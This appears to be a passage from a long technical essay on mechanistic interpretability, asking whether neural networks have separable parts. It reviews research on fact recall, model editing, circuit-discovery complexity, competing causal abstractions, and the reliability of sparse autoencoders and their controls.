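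Most real tasks mix memorisation and generalisation, which the post calls "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals usually take an "s", but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorised. In another example, blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. Neither colour nor shape can be predicted from a point's position, but storing the two together takes less space than storing them separately. For such tasks, the argument applies only to the exceptions. Macrofeatures for the rule do exist, so if a search fails to find them, the tools may be at fault.

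Naming an athlete's sport is close to pure memorisation, but the last token of a name gives some information about the sport, and the name's cultural origin may give more. Real facts are also correlated, like the colours and shapes. Someone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball, and a model that stores both facts could save space by linking them. The argument is therefore weaker for everything a language model has stored about athletes than for their sports alone.

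The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, a task that can only be done by memorisation. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. That fits the argument, but the team left the experiments out of the fourth post because the results were all negative, so readers have little to check.

### Separate by fact, if not by step

A lookup table has no steps, but its entries are independent. Correcting one number in a paper telephone directory, for example, does not affect the others. The machine of 1,000 boxes with random contents similarly had no short description but was easy to divide into parts. Recall could therefore be separable by fact even if it is not separable by step.

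Independence among the entries of a table does not guarantee independence in the network that stores them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, provide a way to express the difference. Take F example inputs, and let *y<sub>i</sub>* be an MLP layer's output on example *i*. If the examples activate the neurons in enough different ways, the layer's output on any input *z* is exactly

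MLP(*z*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*(*z*) *y<sub>i</sub>*,

where *w<sub>i</sub>*(*z*) depends on how closely *z* and example *i* activate the same neurons. Formally, then, the layer is a sum with one entry per fact. But this holds for any sufficiently varied examples, including ones the network never saw in training, so the existence of the sum is no evidence that the network stores facts separately. What matters is cross-talk, the weight that a query about one fact gives to the entries for other facts.

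In the formula, the weight that an example gives to its own entry averages *m*/F, where *m* is the number of neurons and F is the number of examples. In a crowded layer with 10,000 neurons and 100,000 facts, that is 0.1, and the entries for other facts supply the remaining nine tenths of the output. Changing one fact by rewriting only its own entry therefore requires changing the entry ten times as much as the answer should change. If the side effects are spread evenly, the effect on each of the other 99,999 facts is about 1% of the intended change. One edit would do little harm, but if the side effects of different edits are unrelated, they grow with the square root of the number of edits and reach about 30% after 1,000 edits. Facts whose names activate similar neurons would be affected more than this average.

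Separation by fact is therefore a matter of degree, like Simon's near-decomposability, with facts in place of cubicles. Garcia and colleagues also analysed a layer that they built by formula, with inputs and outputs spread evenly in all directions. The score of the right answer exceeds that of any wrong one by at least

1 − *C*√(F log F / (*md*)),

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the layer's input and *C* is a constant. The 1 comes from the fact itself and the rest is cross-talk. The layer can store F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, and no design can do better than that rate. As a layer gets closer to its limit, cross-talk grows until it can cancel the signal. Training that packs in as many facts as possible would thus make facts harder to separate.

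### Entity cells

*MLPs are Hebbians* shows what is possible in principle, and Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for separation in trained models. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most misspellings and variants of his name.

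Yona and colleagues then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. Recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, on a scale where the unmodified model scores 1, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. They also replaced an entity's name in a question with "X", set the activations there to an average over entities, and switched on that entity's neuron. For questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on a different entity's neuron.

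This is good evidence that a trained network can separate what it has stored about one entity from what it has stored about another. It also qualifies the fourth post's argument, because a neuron that stands for Obama is an intermediate result people can understand, even though it is a microfeature. For these entities, recall seems to have at least two steps, identifying the entity and retrieving facts about it. Nanda and colleagues had considered a scheme with one neuron per entity and thought it too wasteful. A network may have enough neurons to do this for a few hundred famous names, but not for every minor athlete.

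These results call for caution. Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the injected signal separately for each entity, which inflates the 63%. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models from other families, and they did not test Pythia. In their list of neurons, Japan and the Empire of Japan share one, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Some of these neurons may respond to the last word of a name more than to the entity. Suppressing a neuron also removes access to everything about Obama at once, so the experiment separates entities but not individual facts about them.

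### Changing one fact at a time

Model editing tests that finer separation more directly. The methods ROME and MEMIT change a stored fact, such as the city where a building stands, by altering the weights of MLP layers. ROME makes a concentrated change, while MEMIT spreads many changes over several layers. Researchers then check whether the model gives the new fact, still gives it when the question is reworded, and keeps its unrelated answers the same, a property they call locality.

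Single edits often pass, but results vary widely when many edits are made in a row. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME's locality and its retention of earlier edits both fell to zero within 25 edits on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J-6B. MEMIT kept both at 100% on GPT-J-6B throughout the same test. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to a diffusion language model, which fills in text in an order other than left to right. Locality fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, but was about 73% after 100, and the model retained nearly all the edited facts. ROME's failure on GPT-J-6B is poor evidence that facts are inseparable, because MEMIT avoided the damage in the same model.

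MEMIT's clean scores may be misleading too. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then gave it passages that contradicted its stored answers about facts the edits had not touched. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer to the passage's. After a cautious editing method based on small trained adjustments, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged to four decimal places. But the preferences varied 36% less across facts, which suggests the model had become worse at deciding when to trust a passage. MEMIT had a similar effect on the preferences and also reduced the exam score from 0.6275 to 0.6050. In three of the five combinations of model and method tested, exam scores fell to the level of guessing while the locality test still looked clean.

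*KLOD* (2026) suggests that something like cross-talk causes such damage. Each edit slightly changes the probabilities of answers it was not meant to affect, and these changes may add up over many edits. Anand also found that the damage from MEMIT did not come from any one layer, and that undoing the edits in any single layer recovered about half of what the model had lost.

Even a perfect edit would not prove that the old fact was a separate part. In a comment on the DeepMind posts, Nanda says that ROME does not really edit facts but inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones". If the old fact is still in the weights, the experiment shows that researchers can add a fact but not that they can locate one already stored. Suppression, as Yona and colleagues used it, gives better evidence about what the network already contains.

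Designers can also build the separation into a model. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes facts in a memory kept apart from the model's main weights, and reports that unrelated knowledge was largely intact after 5,000 edits. Because this separation comes from the architecture, the result is little evidence about ordinary language models, which have no such memory.

### Can researchers draw a box around the lookup?

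The black-box proposal requires a clear boundary around the box, but the facts inside can be entangled to any degree.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford created such a boundary on purpose. Their November 2025 paper, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describes how to build a fact-storing MLP by formula instead of by training. An encoder turns each input into a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a decoder expands the code into the output. They put such an MLP into a single-layer version of the transformer, the usual architecture of language models, and trained the rest of the network to use it. To stop the transformer from storing the facts elsewhere, they removed the connections that carry information around the MLP and froze part of the attention mechanism.

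They could then replace a trained fact-storing MLP with another that stored different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without retraining. In a later test by Garcia and colleagues, with invented facts about books and their authors, changing 10% of the facts by swapping the MLP scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, compared with 0.550 for the best method that edited the existing weights. Predictions of other words hardly changed. Because a swap replaces the whole store, the experiment separates the store from the network that uses it but does not separate one fact from another. The network also had only one layer, whereas the lookup in Pythia extends over five.

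Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a boundary in models that nobody had designed to have one. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction. A direction that serves one memorised passage matters a lot for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so its average curvature is low. A direction that serves a general rule matters moderately for many texts, and its average curvature is high. Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and compared its scores with those of the original:

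| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

They did a similar experiment on an image classifier after giving 10% of its training images random labels, which the classifier could only memorise. The edit cut its recall of the wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. So in a case of nearly pure memorisation, the edit removed most of what the network had memorised and left its general ability intact. It targeted memorisation as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether individual labels can be separated from one another.

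The results for facts in the language model were less clear-cut, which fits the idea of memorisation with rules of thumb. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78%. Common facts may rely on directions that many inputs share, which would make them harder to separate from the rest of the model.

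Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a boundary between recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the components they linked to recall reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling those linked to reasoning reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so the larger drops each amount to four or five questions. This pattern, a double dissociation, is also weaker evidence of separate pathways than it seems, as Plaut and colleagues showed experimentally.

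Arithmetic is the main difficulty for a boundary based on curvature. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model followed exactly the same steps as the original on a word problem about sheep, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. They suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need narrow, specialised directions unrelated to memorisation. In either case, a boundary drawn this way around memorised facts would also include some of the machinery for adding numbers.

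## Could a network have separable parts that no one can find or agree on?

The DeepMind team thought Pythia might recall athletes' sports by adding up the outputs of many weak classifiers. If it does, its layers have parts, and the ontological claim that such a network has no separable parts is false. The claim that current tools can't find the parts is true, but it suggests that better tools would, and perhaps no tool could do so in a reasonable time. Both readings also fit badly when several rival sets of parts explain a network equally well, or when the list of parts is too long for anyone to understand.

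### Parts that take too long to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyzed mathematically how much computation the search for parts requires. They studied multilayer perceptrons and defined a circuit as any subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. The basic problem is to take a network, one input and a number *u*, and either find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that still gives the network's output on that input when all other neurons are removed, or establish that none exists.

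Trying every group of neurons always works, but a network of 50,000 neurons has more than 10<sup>40</sup> groups of ten. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Those problems include many scheduling, packing and routing puzzles for which nobody has found a tractable algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

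The basic circuit problem is NP-hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, had already proved this by turning a well-known puzzle into a network. Given a list of who knows whom, the puzzle is to find *k* people who all know each other. The network has an input neuron, one neuron per person, one neuron per pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. Suppose that a pair's neuron fires only if both people's neurons do, and that the output neuron needs *k*(*k* − 1)/2 active pairs, which is the number of pairs among *k* people. A working circuit must contain that many pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. It gets by with only *k* people if they all know each other, and otherwise it needs more. So the network has a circuit of

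*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2

neurons exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For ten people, that is 45 + 10 + 2 = 57. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore solve the puzzle too.

This network has four layers however many people there are, so keeping networks shallow does not make the problem easy. It would still help if the number of steps grew steeply only with the size of the circuit. Trying all groups of *u* neurons in a network of *n* takes roughly *n<sup>u</sup>* steps, so for circuits of ten neurons, doubling the size of the network multiplies the work by about 1,000. If an algorithm took about 2<sup>*u*</sup> × *n*<sup>2</sup> steps instead, doubling the network would multiply the work by only four. Adolfi and colleagues proved, assuming another widely believed conjecture, that no algorithm of this second kind exists. This holds even if the number of inputs and outputs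 and the largest weight are also small.

Approximation is also hard, since no tractable algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Nor can one guarantee a circuit within any percentage of the smallest size that the user chooses, however small, though this result does not rule out guaranteeing a circuit at most, say, five times the smallest size. Tractable algorithms that may fail on a few networks, or that succeed only with high probability, are ruled out as well.

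Other questions about circuits vary a good deal in difficulty:

| What to find | On known inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that give the network's output on their own | Hard | Harder still |
| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| At most *k* neurons whose activations, copied from another run, bring that run's output with them | Hard | Hard |
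| Any circuit that gives the output on its own, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Tractable | Unknown |
| Whether the output survives every removal from a given small group of neurons | Tractable | Tractable if the network has few inputs |

Even checking a proposed circuit may take too long, because the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set often fail outside it.

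The circuit with one indispensable neuron is easy to find. The full network gives the right output, and we assume an empty one does not. If we add neurons one at a time, in any order, one of them must therefore turn a failing circuit into a working one. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a neuron in a network of 50,000 neurons with about 16 tests. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which deletes components one at a time as long as the output barely changes, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest.

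These worst-case results rule out a tractable algorithm that works for every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle, and training may never produce networks like those. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, is also NP-hard, yet solvers often solve it in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers for the versions of circuit discovery that concern known inputs. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or too big. That evidence is ambiguous, since methods would also disagree if a network contained many equally good circuits.

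Interpretability researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. Arora and colleagues found about 200 neurons in Llama that were enough for subject–verb agreement, without showing that 150 would be too few. The proofs concern subsets of neurons, so parts made of directions or weight components would need their own analysis.

The results bear most directly on the two readings by showing how unequal the burden of proof is. Producing a small circuit and running it is enough to show that one exists for a given input, but as far as anyone knows, there is in general no comparably short proof that none exists. So if D is the set of small circuits, one example can quickly refute the ontological claim that none exists, but that claim may be practically impossible to establish even if it is true.

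Parts that exist but take too much computation to find might deserve their own category, because "the tools tried so far found nothing" sounds temporary and the difficulty may be permanent. The argument against this is that hardness is a property of the general search problem, not of any particular network. For a given network, someone might guess the right circuit or exploit a regularity that the worst case lacks, and the circuit would then be easy to check.

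This case therefore fits the method-limit reading, as long as that reading covers the limits of any feasible search as well as those of present tools.

### Several sets of parts that fit equally well

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious procedure is to compare the first two objects, compare the last two, and then compare the results.

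If every object is either a circle or a square, the answer is yes exactly when the number of circles is even. The order of the objects doesn't matter, so one could also compare the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Or one could compare the first two, compare the result with the third object (counting "same" as a circle, for instance), and compare that result with the fourth. There are 15 ways to arrange three such comparisons, and with suitable coding they all give the right answer on all 16 inputs, so the behaviour gives no reason to favour any one of them.

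Adding inputs can eliminate rival procedures. If triangles are also allowed, the network can be shown a triangle, a circle, a square and another triangle. The first two objects differ and so do the last two, so the answer is yes. A procedure that compares the first object with the fourth and the second with the third finds one match and one mismatch, so it answers no. Looking inside the network can also help, because it may contain a signal for "the first two match" and none for "the first and third match".

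But looking inside a network can leave more than one explanation. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues enumerated candidate explanations for small networks and, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, showed that many algorithms can match the same network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that researchers can also match one network in several ways.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. If a neuron has a high and a low state, one researcher may read "high" as "same" and another as "different". Swapping the labels throughout turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, but each description can be translated exactly into the other. Ten such neurons allow 1,024 labellings of the same mechanism. Another kind of multiplicity comes from redundancy. A network may contain several circuits that can each produce the behaviour alone, in which case each competing description matches a real circuit.

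The difficult rivals are those that posit different steps and still pass every test. The method-limit reading is reasonable for them as long as there is an untried set of wider inputs or a stricter test that could separate them, as happened with the triangles. But if two decompositions agree on every input in X and on every intervention that the chosen standard allows, better tools can't separate them without a change to the standard. Like an ontological claim, this is a fact about the network and the standard together, but it is nearly the opposite of integration, because D contains too many decompositions instead of none. It should have its own name, such as "underdetermined". We can say that an underdetermined network has parts, but not which components they are.

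### When any mapping is allowed

The number of rivals depends on how freely researchers may redescribe the network, and with enough freedom they can find parts where there are none. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example using the same task. A device calculates the whole answer in one step and stores it as D2. It also checks whether the first two objects match and stores the result as D1, which it never uses. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 is then 1 exactly when the last two objects match, and the answer is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. In these new variables, the device follows the three-step procedure.

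No component of the device compares only the last two objects. To change B1 without changing B2, someone has to replace the mechanism behind D2 with one that does, so the intervention adds the part it was supposed to reveal.

The theorem about unrestricted reversible maps works on a much larger scale, but the map again supplies what the network lacks. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations. It also assumes that in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output. The map can therefore turn the result of any intervention into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

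They also followed a 410-million-parameter language model through training. The model began to master the task of working out who receives something only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly to the algorithm at every stage. A linear map became nearly perfect only by the end of training, and it improved roughly in step with the model. When tested on names absent from its training data, the eight-layer map also did badly, which suggests that it had memorised the names.

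Philosophers raised the same problem earlier. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that if a mapping between states is all it takes to implement a computation, the notion of implementation is trivial. A common reply was that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. The 2025 theorem shows that this requirement does not remove the problem, since the matched algorithm gives the right answers under interventions as well as in normal operation.

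Practically every network therefore has parts if any map counts, but most have none if every part must be a separate group of neurons. Until D specifies the allowed maps, the claim that a network has parts is incomplete, and so is the claim that it has none. So having parts that no one can find or agree on is not a third condition that a network might be in.

Limiting which maps are allowed helps, but it is hard to know how strict to be. In one network trained on the matching task with pairs of objects, researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the intermediate comparisons. The comparisons appeared after they rotated the activations, a modest change of description. Banning rotations would have hidden a structure that seems real.

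A method with slightly more freedom than a rotation can find a signal that controls a model's answer even though the model hardly needs it. Llama 3.1 8B is more than 99% accurate at adding two-digit numbers, and a natural guess is that it represents whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this signal. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions, and found a signal that changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted those two dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Language models sometimes compensate for deleted components, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the signal was a parasite feature.

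*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends restricting the search to candidate algorithms from established theories in phonology and syntax. That would exclude a rule by which women take plural verbs. It would help less with the carrying signal, because arithmetic textbooks would lead us to expect carrying. It could also exclude a real mechanism that no linguist has thought of.

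### Parts that only a machine can use

A search for separable parts could succeed but return millions of them, too many for one person to read. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active components in a model with 67 million parameters. If a person needed five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. If the number of components grew in proportion to parameters, which nobody has established, a model with 70 billion parameters would have about ten million, and reading them would take over 400 years of full-time work.

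Length alone is a poor reason to deny that these are parts, as the machine of 1,000 boxes showed. Several hundred people could share the reading. Programmers can find and repair one module of a large operating system even though nobody knows every line of it. A long decomposition is still an ordinary one as long as people can understand each entry when they need it.

The question is harder to answer if the individual entries also make no sense to people. The discussion under the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network could work mainly by manipulating features even if those features were very hard to understand. For example, a component might respond to a property of protein sequences for which biologists have no concept, yet have a precise and stable effect on the output.

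*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Such a decomposition could count under this definition. The paper also treats dividing a network into components and describing what they do as separate steps, so the first could succeed where the second fails. A program that used the list of components to predict failures or remove an unwanted ability would meet the practical part of the definition, whether or not anyone could follow its reasoning. Integration is also supposed to be a property of the network, so it would be odd if a network stopped being integrated because people got better at understanding it.

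Other definitions depend on a human reader. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding "intelligible algorithms" that faithfully simplify a network. Gauderis and colleagues ask for explanations that are concise for a human interpreter, and accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. Without some such requirement, trivial interpretations qualify again. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit formally counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A machine can still use that interpretation by running the network.

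A machine reader raises the same worry as an unrestricted map, because a powerful enough program may predict well from almost any list of parts by working out the answer itself. The second network that Bushnaq and colleagues used to assign importances is larger than the model under study, so some of the explanation may be in that network rather than in the list. A fair test would limit the reader's size, give it the list, and compare its predictions on new inputs with those it makes from a list of arbitrary components. The reader should also need less computation to answer questions about the network than running the network takes. Adolfi and colleagues cite a similar standard, under which an explanation is something one can query efficiently.

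A decomposition that passes this test makes both readings false, since the parts exist and a method has found them. The remaining limit is on what people can survey. Philosophers of mathematics call a proof "unsurveyable" if it is too long for anyone to check by hand, and the word suits such a decomposition too. Calling the network integrated would wrongly suggest that changing one part must disturb all the others. An engineer could use the list of parts to change one without affecting the rest, even without knowing what most of them do.

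## What would show that the parts are missing and the tools are not at fault?

A failed search for parts is good evidence that a network has none only if the search would probably have found them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the network has parts of the stated kind. Let *h* be the tool's hit rate, the chance that it finds such parts when they exist, and let *q* be its false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports parts in a network that has none. After a failure, the probability that the parts exist is

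*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

Starting from *p* = 0.5, the results are:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of parts after a failure | Probability of parts after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.83 |

A weak tool's failure to find parts is little evidence that the network has none. It is even weaker evidence if the tool sometimes gives false alarms, because then it doesn't always fail on a network without parts. If the tool reports parts equally often in networks with and without them, its results are no evidence either way.

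The result also depends on how likely the parts seemed at the start. Someone who begins 90% sure that they exist should still be 31% sure after the 95% tool fails to find them. Repeated failures strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. If five weak tools with no false alarms all fail, and each misses parts for a different reason, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.14. If all five miss the same parts for the same reason, it falls only to 0.41, the same as after one failure.

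Researchers can't measure these rates on a network whose parts are unknown. They need positive controls, systems known to have parts of the stated kind, and negative controls, systems known to have none.

### A chip with known parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a computer chip, the MOS 6502, as a positive control for the methods of neuroscience. Engineers know the chip's parts at every level. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the rest. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring so accurately that a simulation could run the original games for the Atari console, which used an almost identical chip. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours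 of an animal.

They first disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 made no difference, losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and losing any one of the rest stopped some games but not others. The transistors in this last group carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that some games need and others do not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors.

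Other methods gave both true and false results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those examined had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring influence from recordings correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but during Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. A third method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of these results came close to the description engineering students learn, in terms of registers, a decoder and an arithmetic unit.

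So these methods did not have a high hit rate even with complete and noiseless data. They usually reported something, but it was often the wrong part, and the simple calculation leaves out this kind of failure. A control therefore has to check whether a tool found the right parts, not just any parts.

Jonas and Kording point out that they recorded only the start-up of three games, and that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Their results also don't transfer directly to interpretability tools, which were made for a different kind of system and need their own controls.

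### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the share of the variation in a layer's activations that it misses. This share can look misleadingly small, as Delisle and Tan (2026) explain in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large activations put between 70% and 99.9% of all the variation along a single direction. If 99.9% of the variation lies along that direction, an SAE that reproduces that part almost perfectly but misses a third of the rest still captures about 99.97% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B captured 99.96% of the total while missing 33% of the variation outside the main direction. Across the models they studied, SAEs with 64 active entries missed between 12% and 33% of the variation outside it.

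The part of a layer's activations that an SAE misses matters to the model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction can damage the model's predictions several times as much as a random error of the same size.

Delisle and Tan also give an example of a fault in the tool that could be mistaken for evidence that a network layer has no definite features. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points. Of the 50 entries that mattered most to the model's predictions in one SAE, 47 had no counterpart in another, compared with about 27 of 50 entries picked at random. The cause was the dominant direction, which an SAE can build from countless combinations of entries, so each run settles on a different one. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before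 training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries recurred in the affected models, up from between 4% and 39.5%. Some instability remained, as only 44% to 68% of entries recurred across whole dictionaries. The correction also cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

Would a larger dictionary close the gap? Zaher and colleagues studied 844 published SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They used a formula that OpenAI researchers had fitted to one layer of GPT-4. For a fixed number of active entries, the error of a dictionary with *n* entries is

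*A n*<sup>−α</sup> + *B*.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but *B* is a floor that remains at any dictionary size. In GPT-4, α was 0.181, so halving the first term requires a dictionary about 46 times as large. In the Gemma models, α at a similar depth was roughly 0.03 lower, so halving the first term requires a dictionary about 100 times as large, and the term shrank even more slowly in the middle layers.

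The floor matters more to the question of integration, because an error that no dictionary can remove would be a fact about the network. Zaher and colleagues could estimate it at only six layers, where SAEs of at least three sizes were available. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers whose activations lie on more complicated and more strongly curved surfaces. To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The SAEs reproduced the flat ones almost perfectly. On the curved ones, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. A sum of a few fixed directions fits a curved surface only approximately, much as flat tiles fit a dome. Zaher and colleagues note that they have not shown what happens with an unlimited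 dictionary, only that the remaining error falls very slowly over the sizes people can train.

If the floor in SAE error is real, it supports a claim about the network itself, but only about a narrow class of parts, sums of a few fixed directions. It does not make the layer an integrated system, because a layer could keep dates on one curve and colours on another, with no interaction between them, and still leave an SAE with an error that never goes away.

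### Hits and false alarms

An SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features, so reconstruction error does not reveal its hit rate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured the hit rate directly by planting 3,200 features in artificial activations of only 100 numbers each, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE was given the right dictionary size and the right number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered 3 out of 3,200.

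These rates apply to claims about particular features. If an SAE with a hit rate of 8% does not find a sarcasm feature, the probability that the feature exists falls only from 0.5 to 0.48. With a hit rate of 43%, it falls to 0.36. The probability would fall less for a rare feature. Korznikov and colleagues also made their planted features independent of one another, and they expect more realistic data to be harder.

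A network trained to predict chess moves from game transcripts can serve as a control, because it has to keep track of the board and researchers know where the pieces are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a test by Karvonen and colleagues. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen property from the activations, scored 0.98 on two measures of how much of the board they recovered. The best SAEs scored 0.48 and 0.85. They missed a good deal of information that was in the network and easy to read. SAEs for an untrained network scored 0.11 and 0.01 on the same measures, so false alarms explain few of the hits in the trained network.

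Two results in the chess study would be easy to misread. In the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on the second measure. But many pieces stand on their starting squares, which is easy to guess, and the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left those squares out. The study also covered 15 strategic concepts. Even the probes fell short of a high standard on six of them, and the SAEs did worst on the same six. The SAEs may have failed there because the network does not represent these concepts clearly.

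In language models, untrained networks are much harder to tell apart from trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A separate language model described each SAE entry and then tried to use the description to recognise where the entry was active. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The score dropped to near chance only when the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that SAEs reproduced about the same share of the variation in a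 trained and an untrained Pythia-70M.

A random network is an imperfect negative control, though, because it scrambles the words it receives without erasing them. An SAE entry that responds to one particular word has therefore found something real. Heap and colleagues consider this possibility, and they also found a difference that did not show up in the scores. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The random network is therefore a negative control for features that training produced, and the usual scores do poorly on it.

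Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by restricting the tool instead of the network. They forced every dictionary entry to stay close to a random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of precise changes to the model's answers, compared with 0.72. When the directions could not move at all, SAEs scored only about 0.6 on the second test, so that score is somewhat informative. But a dictionary that has learned little about the model can still score well.

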